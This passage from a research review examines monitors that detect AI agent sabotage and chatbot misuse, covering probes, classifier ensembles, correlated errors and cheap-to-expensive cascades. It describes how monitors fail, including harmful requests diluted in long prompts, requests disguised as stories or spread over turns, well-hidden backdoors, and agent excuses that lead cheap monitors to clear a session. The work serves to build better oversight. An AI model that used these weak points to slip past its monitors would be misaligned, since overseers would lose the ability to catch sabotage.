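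| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging fails when a harmful request is a small part of a long prompt. Suppose a probe flags a prompt if its average token score is above zero, and tokens in a harmful request score 6 while all others score −2. A prompt with 300 harmful tokens and 100 others averages 4, so the probe flags it. If the same 300 tokens are in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −1.997, barely above the −2 it would be without the request, and the probe doesn't flag the prompt.

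Using the highest score avoids this, but it makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If one harmless token in ten million scores high enough to set off the probe, false alarms occur on about 0.01% of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens and 9% of those with 900,000 tokens.

As a fix, the researchers adopted a compromise between the two. The probe takes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages, so one odd token has less influence, and the rest of the prompt can't dilute a harmful passage. The researchers still trained the probe only on short prompts. Adding long prompts to the training data of an ordinary attention probe worked about as well but made training 22 times as expensive.

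The thresholds may have caused part of the original failure, because the researchers set them using short prompts. The probe missed 88% of long attacks but raised no false alarms on long prompts, so it might do better with a lower threshold for long prompts. The researchers didn't report testing this. The problem also affected a prompted monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller language model that missed 55% of the long attacks.

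The new design helped little with some other kinds of unfamiliar input. The ten-token probe missed 42% of harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as part of a story. It also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, even though it had been trained on such attacks.

For an agent monitor, session length is a foreseeable difference between training and use. STRIDE's sessions are typically about 4,500 tokens long, while many of the SHADE Arena sessions exceed 24,000. A developer can test the effect of length in advance by inserting known sabotage into long harmless sessions. Disguises are harder to prepare for because nobody has a full list of them.

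### Detecting flaws in code

Inserted backdoors are among the kinds of sabotage that worry developers most. Storf and colleagues tested for them directly in their Infrastructure-as-Code environment, where agents added weaknesses such as hidden administrator accounts to cloud settings. Kimi K2.6 scored 0.922 there before any optimisation and 0.943 after fine-tuning, so there was little room for improvement. But a hidden account in a settings file may be much easier to spot than a backdoor spread over several files of a large program.

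Research on ordinary security flaws gives a better idea of what specialised training can do for code. *SecCodePRM* (2026) presents a 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge the security of code, including incomplete code. On SVEN, a benchmark of vulnerable code, it had the best accuracy and the best F1 score, a measure that rewards both catching flaws and avoiding false alarms. The models it beat included GPT-oss-120B, a far larger general-purpose model from OpenAI, whose alarms were more often right but which missed more flaws. The flaws were general vulnerabilities, not backdoors that someone had planted and tried to disguise.

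Earlier work on detecting vulnerabilities suggests caution about such results. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) introduced PrimeVul, a dataset with more accurate labels and more realistic code than earlier ones. Its researchers fine-tuned models on an older dataset, BigVul, and tested them on both to see how much BigVul's flaws had distorted earlier results. They also measured the share of vulnerabilities missed when the false alarm rate was at most 0.5%, which is one-fortieth of the highest rate included in Storf and colleagues' measure.

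Detectors have not done well on the more realistic data. *Vulnerability Detection in Popular Programming Languages with Language Models* (2024) identifies low F1 scores as the main problem with results on PrimeVul and another dataset, DiverseVul. The DiverseVul study also found that models had trouble with software projects missing from their training data. A detector may have learned the habits of particular programmers along with the signs of a flaw. Testing a monitor on new examples of sabotage in repositories from its training data could therefore greatly overstate how well it works.

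### When training pays

A narrow target seems to help, though the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's classifiers looked for one kind of forbidden information, whereas Storf and colleagues' monitors had to recognise any hidden aim in any kind of work. But probes learned to recognise high-stakes conversations reasonably well, even though that category is broad and rather vague, and the Gemini probes failed on longer prompts despite having a narrow target.

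Realistic data also helped the probes when McKenzie and colleagues added a few real conversations and when Google's researchers added long prompts. Storf and colleagues tried realistic sessions and didn't get a better monitor, but their experiment had its own problems.

The model's existing ability probably matters most. A new probe gets all of its ability from training, but Kimi K2.6 could already recognise most of the sabotage and mainly needed a better prompt. In AgentDojo, changing only the instructions raised its score from 0.731 to 0.990.

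Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse than a smaller model with fine-tuning, even though it surely had a good deal of knowledge about chemistry. It had no way to determine exactly where Anthropic wanted to draw the line between acceptable and forbidden chemistry, and its training had included few of the tricks people use to disguise a request. Thousands of examples can convey both better than a prompt can.

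Sabotage monitors may have a similar gap in their knowledge. In 45% of the misses that Ben-Levi and colleagues sorted, the monitor had noticed the harmful behaviour but misjudged it. Examples could teach a monitor how much weight to give an agent's excuses when something in the record contradicts them, but when nothing does, a better-trained monitor will still have to guess.

These experiments differ in too many ways to show which factor matters most. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, had a narrower target than the Kimi monitor but were also trained much more thoroughly. A fairer comparison would fine-tune one copy of a model on a single kind of sabotage and another on many kinds, with the same number of examples and graded scores for both. It would then test both copies on sessions from environments that neither had seen.

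## Experiments on combining monitors

The earlier calculations on combining monitors used invented values for r, the correlation between the monitors' errors. Software engineers began measuring something very similar in the 1980s.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most versions give. This makes failures extremely rare if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, which ran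 it on a million more. A 28th program, which had already been through several million tests, supplied the correct answers.

The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

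Copying is an unlikely explanation, because in a first analysis every shared fault involved students from both universities. One such fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Some students computed the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do, and more than one forgot the 180-degree case. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

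Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. Alternatively, testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. A developer who tests several monitors on the same obvious sabotage and fixes whatever each one misses could end up with monitors that all miss the same subtle sabotage.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. The experiment did use only one fairly small program, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) also cites later work by Hatton showing that using several versions can still improve reliability even when they don't fail independently.

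Failures are also not independent when language models write the programs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems. Groups of three program versions achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and groups of five achieved 44%. When all the versions came from one model, the figure was below 30%.

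### Shared errors among language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
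| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Comparing pairs of models with each other is more informative than comparing them with random choice, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. On Helm, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average did so about 13 points more often than two average models. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a company added 7 points, sharing an architecture added 8, and a one standard deviation increase in both models' accuracy added 5. Buying monitors from different companies may therefore help little if both are strong models.

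This measure doesn't carry over directly to monitors that only flag or clear a session, because two such monitors that are both wrong always give the same answer. For them it matters how often they are wrong about the same session. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that covers this case:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

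The expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. For multiple-choice questions, the observed agreement uses the probability each model gives to each answer. If two independent monitors give yes-or-no verdicts and each is right on 80% of sessions, they are both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5, and they are both wrong on 12% of sessions.

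Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group that came from other developers. On both benchmarks, mistakes were more similar among the more accurate models. Similarity increased only slightly with question difficulty, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The models date from early 2025 or before, and all the questions were multiple-choice.

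In another experiment, nine models judged the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). A monitor could be similarly lenient towards an agent that shares its misconceptions, so a developer has to consider how much a monitor resembles both the agent and the other monitors.

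More recent measurements suggest that these correlations are hard to avoid. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from Qwen models that differed only in their random seed, and found error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. By the variance formula, unlimited monitors with a correlation of 0.37 are equivalent to at most 2.7 independent ones, while those with a correlation of 0.24 are equivalent to at most 4.2. But sharing a model family or prompt style didn't consistently raise the correlation.

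Kohli found that combining judges could be worse than using the best one. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another and did two similar tasks. Their majority vote was 72.0% accurate on the first dataset, compared with 71.8% for the best judge. On the other two, the majority vote was 77.7% and 88.7% accurate, compared with 84.2% and 91.2% for the best judge. Picking the best judge after seeing the results slightly overstates its accuracy, but probably not by six points. In the first dataset, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Better ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors, even when they used the correct answers.

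### Skill and diversity in code monitors

*Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) tested monitors on detecting sabotage, which those judges weren't looking for. It used 24 open models as monitors on 1,375 short programs, 172 of which contained a backdoor written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models came from nine lineages (groups that share a pretraining origin), and the largest had 32 billion parameters. Their partial AUROC up to a false alarm rate of 10% ranged from 0.028 to 0.803, compared with 0.05 for guessing.

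Better monitors agreed with each other more. On programs with backdoors, the average correlation between two monitors' scores was about 0.18 among weak monitors and 0.58 among competent ones from different lineages. Jha attributes this to competent monitors recognising the same detectable backdoors and weak monitors making different mistakes. Most of the diversity in a group of weak monitors is therefore noise. The high correlation among competent monitors is also worrying because it means they tend to give low scores to the same well-hidden backdoors.

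Jha then averaged the scores of every pair. On average, a pair scored below its better member, by 0.013 among the weakest quarter of pairs and by 0.175 among the strongest. This is partly due to the comparison, because strong pairs are measured against a stronger monitor and a plain average gives a poor monitor as much weight as a good one. In a fairer test, monitors were chosen on one set of programs and tried on backdoors from six other sets, each by a different attacker model. The best single monitor scored 0.733 and the best panel of three scored 0.723, so the panel used three times as many model calls without improving the score.

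Using different lineages didn't help either. Replacing a monitor's partner with an equally capable one from another lineage lowered the partial AUROC by 0.008, which is consistent with no effect. The experiment was too small to detect a benefit below about 0.01, and some lineages had only one member. Results like these can also depend on which monitors are tested. With 22 monitors, Jha found that monitors from the same lineage agreed with each other significantly more than monitors from different lineages did, but the difference was no longer significant when two more monitors were added.

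### A probe and a classifier

Combining monitors that read different inputs gave better results. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe improvements to Anthropic's system for blocking answers about weapons. They trained a probe on activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, the model they wanted to protect, and compared it with two fine-tuned language models that read the conversation as text. The larger one, the "small" classifier, was based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the "extra-small" one was about a third of its size.

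The test used about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to extract forbidden information. None of these people had contributed to the classifiers' training data. Each system had a threshold at which it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

They combined the scores as logits. If a classifier puts the probability of harm at p, the logit is z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50% and becomes large as p approaches 1. The combined score is a weighted average:

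z = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂

Suppose the probe puts the probability of harm at 99.9% and the text classifier puts it at 30%. The logits are 6.91 and −0.85, and with equal weights they average 3.03, which corresponds to a probability of 95%. Averaging the probabilities instead would give 65%. Averaging logits gives a very confident monitor more influence. This follows from the likelihood ratio rule when the monitors' evidence is independent, because the logarithms of independent likelihood ratios add.

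The probe combined with the small classifier let through the fewest attacks, substantially fewer than either did alone. Combining the two text classifiers helped only modestly, although that pair took more compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues also found a lower rank correlation between the probe's scores and the small classifier's than between the two text classifiers' scores.

The probe itself needs almost no compute. A probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs an estimated 377,000 operations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. When the small classifier read only the exchanges that the probe flagged as suspicious, the combination beat the small classifier alone with about a hundredth of the compute.

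The lower correlation is probably only part of the explanation. The probe alone did better than the extra-small classifier and almost as well as the small one, so the winning pair also had the stronger members. The probe used the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, a more capable model than either text classifier, so it may have detected some attacks that they missed. A pair that replaced the probe with a text classifier fine-tuned from Sonnet 4 would have been a useful comparison. The researchers also chose α on the test set, but this matters little because equal weights were close to the best.

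### Estimating reliability from agreement

Equal weights work well for two similarly good monitors. To combine dozens of monitors of differing quality, a developer needs to know how reliable each one is, which normally takes many labelled examples. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) presents Weaver, a method that reduces the number of labelled examples needed. The verifiers it combines are language models and reward models that judge whether an answer is correct.

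Weaver converts each verifier's scores to yes or no, discards the least reliable verifiers, and estimates the reliability of the rest from how often they agree. Suppose half of all answers are correct and three verifiers have the following rates, which the developer doesn't know:

| Verifier | Approves correct answers | Approves incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% |
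| 3 | 60% | 40% |

Each approves half of the answers overall, so if their verdicts were unrelated, any two would both approve 25%. In fact verifiers 1 and 2 both approve 37%, 1 and 3 both approve 29%, and 2 and 3 both approve 28%. The developer can observe these figures without any labels. If the verifiers' mistakes are independent, the excess over 25% for verifiers i and j is

Eᵢⱼ = π(1 − π)dᵢdⱼ

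where π is the share of answers that are correct and d is the difference between a verifier's two approval rates. Three pairs give three equations with three unknowns, and solving for the first verifier gives

d₁² = (E₁₂ × E₁₃) / (E₂₃ × π(1 − π)) = (0.12 × 0.04) / (0.03 × 0.25) = 0.64

So d₁ is 0.8, assuming the verifier is better than chance. Since it approves half of the answers overall, its two rates must be 90% and 10%. Weaver fits equations of this kind for all pairs at once. It needs labels mainly to estimate π, and it gets them from 1% of the questions, which is typically five to ten questions.

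It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each answer is correct. If verifier 1, the best of the three, approves an answer and the other two reject it, the approval outweighs the rejections. The odds that the answer is correct are 9 × 1/4 × 2/3 = 1.5, or a probability of 60%.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver with 33 verifiers on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and Weaver picked one.

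| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice among the 100 answers | 91.9% |

These are large gains from models that vary widely in quality. But the method assumes that verifiers make independent mistakes given the correct label, and the measurements above show that language models often don't. In the example, suppose that verifiers 2 and 3 share some mistakes and both approve 33% of answers instead of 28%. The equations count these shared mistakes as evidence of skill, so they put verifier 2's accuracy at 99% instead of 80%, and verifier 1's at about 75% instead of 90%. Weaver's results show that the method can work well anyway, perhaps because 33 verifiers provide many more pairs to fit.

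Rare harm would make the problem much worse for monitors. If one session in 10,000 is harmful, detecting real harm should make two monitors with d of 0.8 and 0.6 flag the same session only about 0.005 percentage points more often than chance. If each monitor also falsely flags 1% of harmless sessions, and half of each monitor's false alarms are on sessions the other flags too, these shared false alarms add about 0.49 points, roughly a hundred times as much. The method would then mostly measure which monitors raise the same false alarms. A developer could avoid this by estimating reliability on artificial data with plenty of sabotage, but those examples already have labels.

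### One well-trained monitor or several

A developer with several sets of training examples could train a separate monitor on each set, or one monitor on all of them. One view is that the single monitor does about as well, provided that all the models are trusted. It can learn from every set, and the money saved by not running several monitors can pay for a stronger model.

The other view is that monitors with different inputs, prompts or training detect different things. Koran, Yun and colleagues found support for this in a 2026 experiment that Jha describes. They built twelve monitors from GPT-4.1-mini, varying the prompts or fine-tuning. A single call to the larger GPT-4.1, at about the same cost, did worse than 94.6% of the diverse five-monitor ensembles. The best diverse group of three gained 2.4 times as much as a group of three identical monitors.

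Jha used the same collection of backdoors and found no benefit, mainly because Koran and colleagues measured the gain over one baseline monitor, while Jha measured it over the best member of the ensemble. With six prompts for one model, Qwen3-8B, Jha's best ensemble scored 0.226, about 50% higher than the baseline's 0.149. But the best single prompt scored 0.228, and the worst scored 0.069. Combining prompts therefore protects a developer from relying on a bad prompt, but adds little if the developer has labelled examples of sabotage to identify the best one.

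The case for combining monitors with different inputs is stronger. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining the scores of their probe and text classifiers helped even though both were trained on the same artificial conversations, so the gain couldn't have come from pooling data. There is much less evidence for using different base models. Jha found no benefit from it. Mixing models did help the programs written by language models, but the gain was less than half of what independence would have given.

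None of these experiments directly compares one monitor trained on pooled data with several trained on separate parts of it. The closest evidence for pooling comes from Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who trained a single model with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined verdicts. It kept about 98% of the full ensemble's accuracy, so one small model can apparently replace 33 larger ones with little loss, at least on new questions from the same benchmarks. Producing its training data still requires running the ensemble first.

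These experiments also lack an agent that adapts to the monitors. Jha varied which model wrote the backdoors, but none of those models was responding to the monitors in the test. Weaver's answers came from a model that was trying to answer correctly. The people who wrote the 7,000 attacks in Anthropic's test were trying to get past safeguards, but if those safeguards read only text, as Anthropic's earlier classifiers did, nobody had yet tried to fool the probe. The probe would then look more independent than it would be against an attacker who knew about it. People later attacked the finished system, but it differed from earlier versions in several ways, so their results don't isolate the effect of combining scores.

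An adaptive agent could shift the comparison between one pooled monitor and two separate monitors in either direction. To evade the pooled monitor, it needs to find only one weakness. Adding a second monitor that reads activations could force the agent to find a disguise that works on both, but if the second monitor also reads text and had similar training, the same excuse might work on both.

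## Experiments on cheap monitors that escalate to expensive ones

Combining Anthropic's probe and text classifier took little compute because the classifier read only the exchanges that the probe escalated. Several research groups have built such cascades and measured how much compute they save and how much they miss. Anthropic's and Google's systems detect people misusing a chatbot, while others identify high-stakes conversations or predict which of two texts people prefer, so only some of the results apply to agents that sabotage their work.

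### A small classifier in front of a larger one

Anthropic's 2025 system had one classifier for the user's request and another for the chatbot's answer. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the request classifier with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request, updates its assessment as the chatbot writes, and works without a separate answer classifier. Including the request helps because an answer that looks harmless by itself can be plainly harmful as a reply to a particular question.

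To test it, they paid people to try to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. They counted an attack as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The old pair of classifiers had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries. The exchange classifier had two in 226,000, about half the rate, but cost 50% more to run.

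They then built a cascade to bring the cost down. Its second stage is an exchange classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The first stage is a smaller exchange classifier that costs about a third as much, reads everything and passes on about 10%. If the second stage costs 1 per exchange, the average cost is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433

The first stage contributes 0.333 to this total, or 77% of it, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. In the earlier worked example, escalations made up most of the cost because the second monitor was 100 times as expensive as the first. Here it is only three times as expensive, so escalating less would save little.

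The cascade costs 5.4 times less than the original exchange classifier, but only part of this saving comes from escalation. By the arithmetic above, the cascade costs 2.3 times less than running its second stage on everything. The rest of the saving comes from newer models and a more efficient pipeline. Cunningham and colleagues credit the updated second stage alone with a threefold saving, which would leave a factor of only 1.8 for escalation.

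The cascade had five serious failures in 569,000 queries, or 0.88 per 100,000. The single exchange classifier had two in fewer queries, or 0.89 per 100,000. These counts are too small to show that the two perform equally well. At 95% confidence, the cascade's true failure rate could be anywhere from about a sixth of the single classifier's to ten times as high.

Other evidence is mixed. Attackers needed an average of 33 hours to find a serious failure in the cascade, less than they needed for the single classifier. Experts outside the bounty programme also found methods that worked on all the questions, though this took considerable effort and automated tools. But Anthropic had made the attackers' job easier by giving them sample questions with scoring guides, and had raised the top reward to $35,000. It had also replaced four of the eight questions, so the two tests weren't identical.

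### A probe as the first stage

The first stage used most of the compute, so the next step was to reduce its share to almost nothing. In Anthropic's final system, a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for an escalated exchange is a weighted average of both monitors' logits, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

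With a probe that uses almost no compute, the cascade uses on average 5.5% of the second stage's compute, compared with 43.3% for the previous cascade. That is 7.9 times less, in line with the roughly eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. The saving is about 40-fold compared with the original exchange classifier.

The probe has to score an answer before the chatbot has finished writing it, which makes training harder. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, and one of them later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would apply the label "harmful" to every token of that answer, so the probe would learn to give the shared paragraph a 50% probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful. The probe then incurs almost no penalty for treating the opening as harmless. They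 also averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that a single odd word can't set off an alarm. Each change reduced the share of successful attacks, and the two together worked best.

| System | Relative cost | Serious failures | Attack queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
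| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system's 0.05% refusal rate comes from a trial on a month of real traffic, starting in December 2025. The rate is far below the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first classifiers, but slightly above the rate for the two systems just before it. In a million exchanges, the final system would refuse about 500 and the previous cascade about 360. An earlier version of the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, which may explain the increase.

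The final system had the lowest rate of serious failures, and in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying, testers found no method that worked on all eight questions. But that rate rests on only one failure, and testers would have found one or none about 48% of the time even if the system were exactly as vulnerable as the previous cascade. The evidence for the cost saving is much stronger than the evidence for any gain in robustness.

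### Escalating the uncertain middle

Anthropic's probe escalates the exchanges it scores as most suspicious. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a cascade that escalates only the prompts whose probe scores fall between two thresholds. When the cascade escalated to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

The share of prompts sent to Flash is unclear, because one description of the best cascade gives 8% and another gives about 3%. Even 3% would cost more than a fiftieth if the escalated prompts were of average length, so they may have been shorter.

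The error here is a weighted average of error rates on nine test sets. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on legitimate cybersecurity questions 2. Flash alone has an error of 2.0%, and the probe alone has 2.6%.

The results depend heavily on the weights. When the researchers cut the weight of a missed attack from 5 to 1, the probe's error fell to 0.9% and Flash's only to 1.3%. They reset the probe's threshold to suit the new weights, but couldn't adjust Flash because it gave only yes-or-no answers. A developer more worried about misses would therefore want to escalate different prompts from one more worried about false alarms.

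A more expensive second stage didn't help. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16% of short attacks, compared with 9% for Flash. Cascades with Flash did better at every level of spending, even though the researchers didn't count the cost of Pro's written reasoning.

The cascade may not actually have a lower error than Flash. The 95% confidence intervals overlap for most of the cascades and single monitors the researchers compared. Much of the uncertainty comes from training the probe. The researchers trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data, but another 100 might have produced a noticeably better or worse probe. They also used the test results to choose the best share to escalate, which makes the cascade look slightly better than it is. They don't consider this a serious problem because they varied only one setting.

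The monitors did poorly against adaptive attackers. When Pro disguised harmful requests as stories, the probe missed 42% of them, Flash missed 21% and Pro missed 34%. A cascade can catch some of the requests that the probe misses, but only those that leave the probe unsure. The researchers acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. In a separate experiment, an attacking model got ten attempts at each request and could see which earlier attempts had worked. It did no better than it would have with ten independent first attempts, so an attacker's success may depend more on persistence than on skill.

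Attackers who retry also affect how a developer should set the thresholds. If one pair of thresholds escalates 4% of prompts and another escalates 8%, picking between them at random, with equal odds, would meet a budget of 6%. But an attacker could then resend the same prompt until the more favourable pair applied. The researchers prove that the most accurate cascade never needs this randomness, so a developer who isn't tied to an exact budget can use fixed thresholds.

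### The same compute spent in different ways

A cascade that uses less compute than a large monitor might still perform worse than a smaller monitor that uses the same compute as the cascade. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by plotting performance against compute for several language-model monitors, with and without a probe that scored conversations first. Their cascades sent between 10% and 100% of conversations to the language model, choosing those whose probe scores were closest to the median, and then averaged the probe's and language model's scores.

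A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B did as well when it read only the 40% of conversations that the probe was least sure about as when it read all of them without a probe. Adding a probe also typically improved performance for the same amount of compute. Averaging the probe's scores with those of a fine-tuned Gemma model with 1 billion parameters improved the results, even though the Gemma model did worse than the probe alone.

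The exception was the strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The probe made it cheaper to approach that monitor's best performance, but no cascade exceeded it. A developer who can afford to run the best available monitor on everything would therefore gain little from this probe, except savings to spend on something stronger, such as human review.

McKenzie and colleagues used AUROC for this comparison, so the results don't show how the cascades perform at low false alarm rates. Their way of choosing which conversations the language model reads, a band around the median probe score, would also need to change if harm were rare. Half of their test conversations are high-stakes, so the median falls roughly between the high-stakes conversations and the rest, where the probe is most likely to be wrong. If only one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, the median would be an ordinary harmless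 conversation. The language model would then read thousands of harmless conversations, while the probe alone decided the suspicious ones. A developer monitoring for rare sabotage would have to centre the band on the score where the probe starts to raise alarms.

### A guaranteed rate of agreement with people

None of these cascades offers any assurance about its error rate on new cases. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) develops a way to provide one. The judges are language models that decide which of two texts people would prefer. Each judge gives a verdict and a confidence. If the confidence is above a threshold, the system accepts the verdict, and otherwise it asks a stronger judge. If the last judge is also unsure, the system gives no verdict.

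The user chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and an acceptable risk of missing it, such as 10%. The system sets each threshold using several hundred cases that people have labelled. It starts with a very strict threshold and relaxes it gradually. At each step, it counts how often the judge disagreed with people and calculates how high the true disagreement rate could plausibly be.

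Suppose a single judge, at a strict threshold, decides 200 of the labelled cases and disagrees with people on 12. The observed disagreement rate is 6%, and with 90% confidence the true rate is below 8.8%, which meets the 10% target. At a looser threshold, the judge decides 300 cases and disagrees on 24. The observed rate of 8% is still below the target, but the true rate could be as high as 10.4%, so the system keeps the last threshold that passed.

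In a cascade, each judge goes through this procedure using only the cases that earlier judges passed on, and the tolerated risk is divided among the judges. Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral-7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on real chatbot conversations. They set a target of 85% agreement and repeated the experiment 1,000 times with different random splits of the data.

| Method | Cases decided | Runs that reached 85% agreement |
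|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 decides when its stated confidence is at least 85% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4 with a threshold that just met the target on the labelled cases | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade with the guarantee | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The second row shows how overconfident GPT-4 was. To measure confidence better, Jung and colleagues asked each judge the same question five times, each time with a different set of examples of people's choices, and treated disagreement among the five answers as low confidence. This roughly halved the gap between GPT-4's confidence and its actual rate of agreement, but the cascade in the table cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every case. With a single question per judge, the cascade cost about a third less than GPT-4 and decided nearly as many cases.

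The guarantee has several conditions:

- The labelled cases must be a random sample of the same kind of cases that the system will judge later.
- Disagreement with people must generally rise as the threshold gets looser.
- It covers only the cases that the system decides, which leaves out 37% of the cases in this test.
- It promises agreement with the majority of the people who did the labelling, who may themselves be wrong.

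The first condition doesn't have to hold exactly. Jung and colleagues set the thresholds using answers from one group of chatbots and tested the system on answers from another. The system still reached each target in more than 90% of runs, although at the 85% target it decided only 55% of cases. But the second group's answers weren't meant to mislead the judges.

For a sabotage monitor, a guarantee of overall agreement with careful reviewers would be nearly worthless. If one session in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that clears everything agrees with them 99.99% of the time. A developer would need a separate guarantee for harmful sessions, which takes surprisingly few examples. If a monitor catches all of 22 randomly chosen cases of real sabotage, the developer can be 90% confident that it misses at most 10% of such cases. But nobody has a random sample of real sabotage, and the guarantee would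 no longer hold if agents changed their methods.

Escalating only when a judge is unsure can also miss well-hidden sabotage. Jung and colleagues found that their judges tended to withhold a verdict on cases that people also disagreed about, which is reassuring when the aim is to predict people's preferences. But well-hidden sabotage may not look ambiguous. If an agent gives a convincing excuse, the cheap monitor may confidently clear the session, and the expensive monitor will never see it.

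### Cascades for agents

A developer can calculate the cost of monitoring for sabotage in the same way, because the calculation doesn't depend on what a monitor is meant to detect. The error rates may not carry over, however. Anthropic's classifiers detect information about weapons, and the Gemini probe detects requests for help with cyberattacks, but an agent that sabotages its work may never mention a suspicious subject. In the session with the trimmed safety benchmark, each step looks fairly ordinary, and a monitor can detect the harm only by connecting the steps.

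Long sessions also reduce the savings. Anthropic's probe escalates 5.5% of exchanges. If a monitor escalated 5.5% of an agent's steps, and the steps were independent, 94% of sessions with 50 steps would have at least one escalation. An expensive monitor that read the whole session each time would read almost everything. If it read only the escalated step, it might miss the other steps that make that one suspicious. To escalate only 5.5% of sessions, the first stage could escalate only about 0.11% of steps. In real traffic, escalations probably cluster in certain sessions, so the problem may be less severe. A developer can check this by measuring the share of sessions with an escalation.

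False alarms add up in the same way. A rate of 0.05% per step would become 2.5% per session, or about 25,000 false alarms in a million sessions.

In some ways, misuse is harder to detect than sabotage. The people who attacked Anthropic's systems sent hundreds of thousands of queries and could see which ones got through, while an agent usually gets no such feedback. A monitor of agents can also be slower, since a developer can pause an agent or review its work afterwards, whereas a chatbot's user is waiting for an answer.

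A probe may have an advantage in long sessions. The activations at step 40 depend on everything the model has read so far, so a probe may be able to pick up connections between steps without a second model rereading the record. But the probe relies on activations from the agent itself, which is the model under suspicion. McKenzie and colleagues suggest using probes to detect scheming but leave this to future work.

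The nearest evidence on harm spread over several steps comes from the Gemini tests with attacks that develop over several turns. Flash missed 14% of these attacks and the probe missed 26%. Training the probe on more conversations of this kind might help, because they made up only 41 of its 3,175 training examples. But the probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reads only what users send, and the researchers did not test whether it could flag a model partway through the model's own work.

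## Whether the gains reach monitors much weaker than the agent

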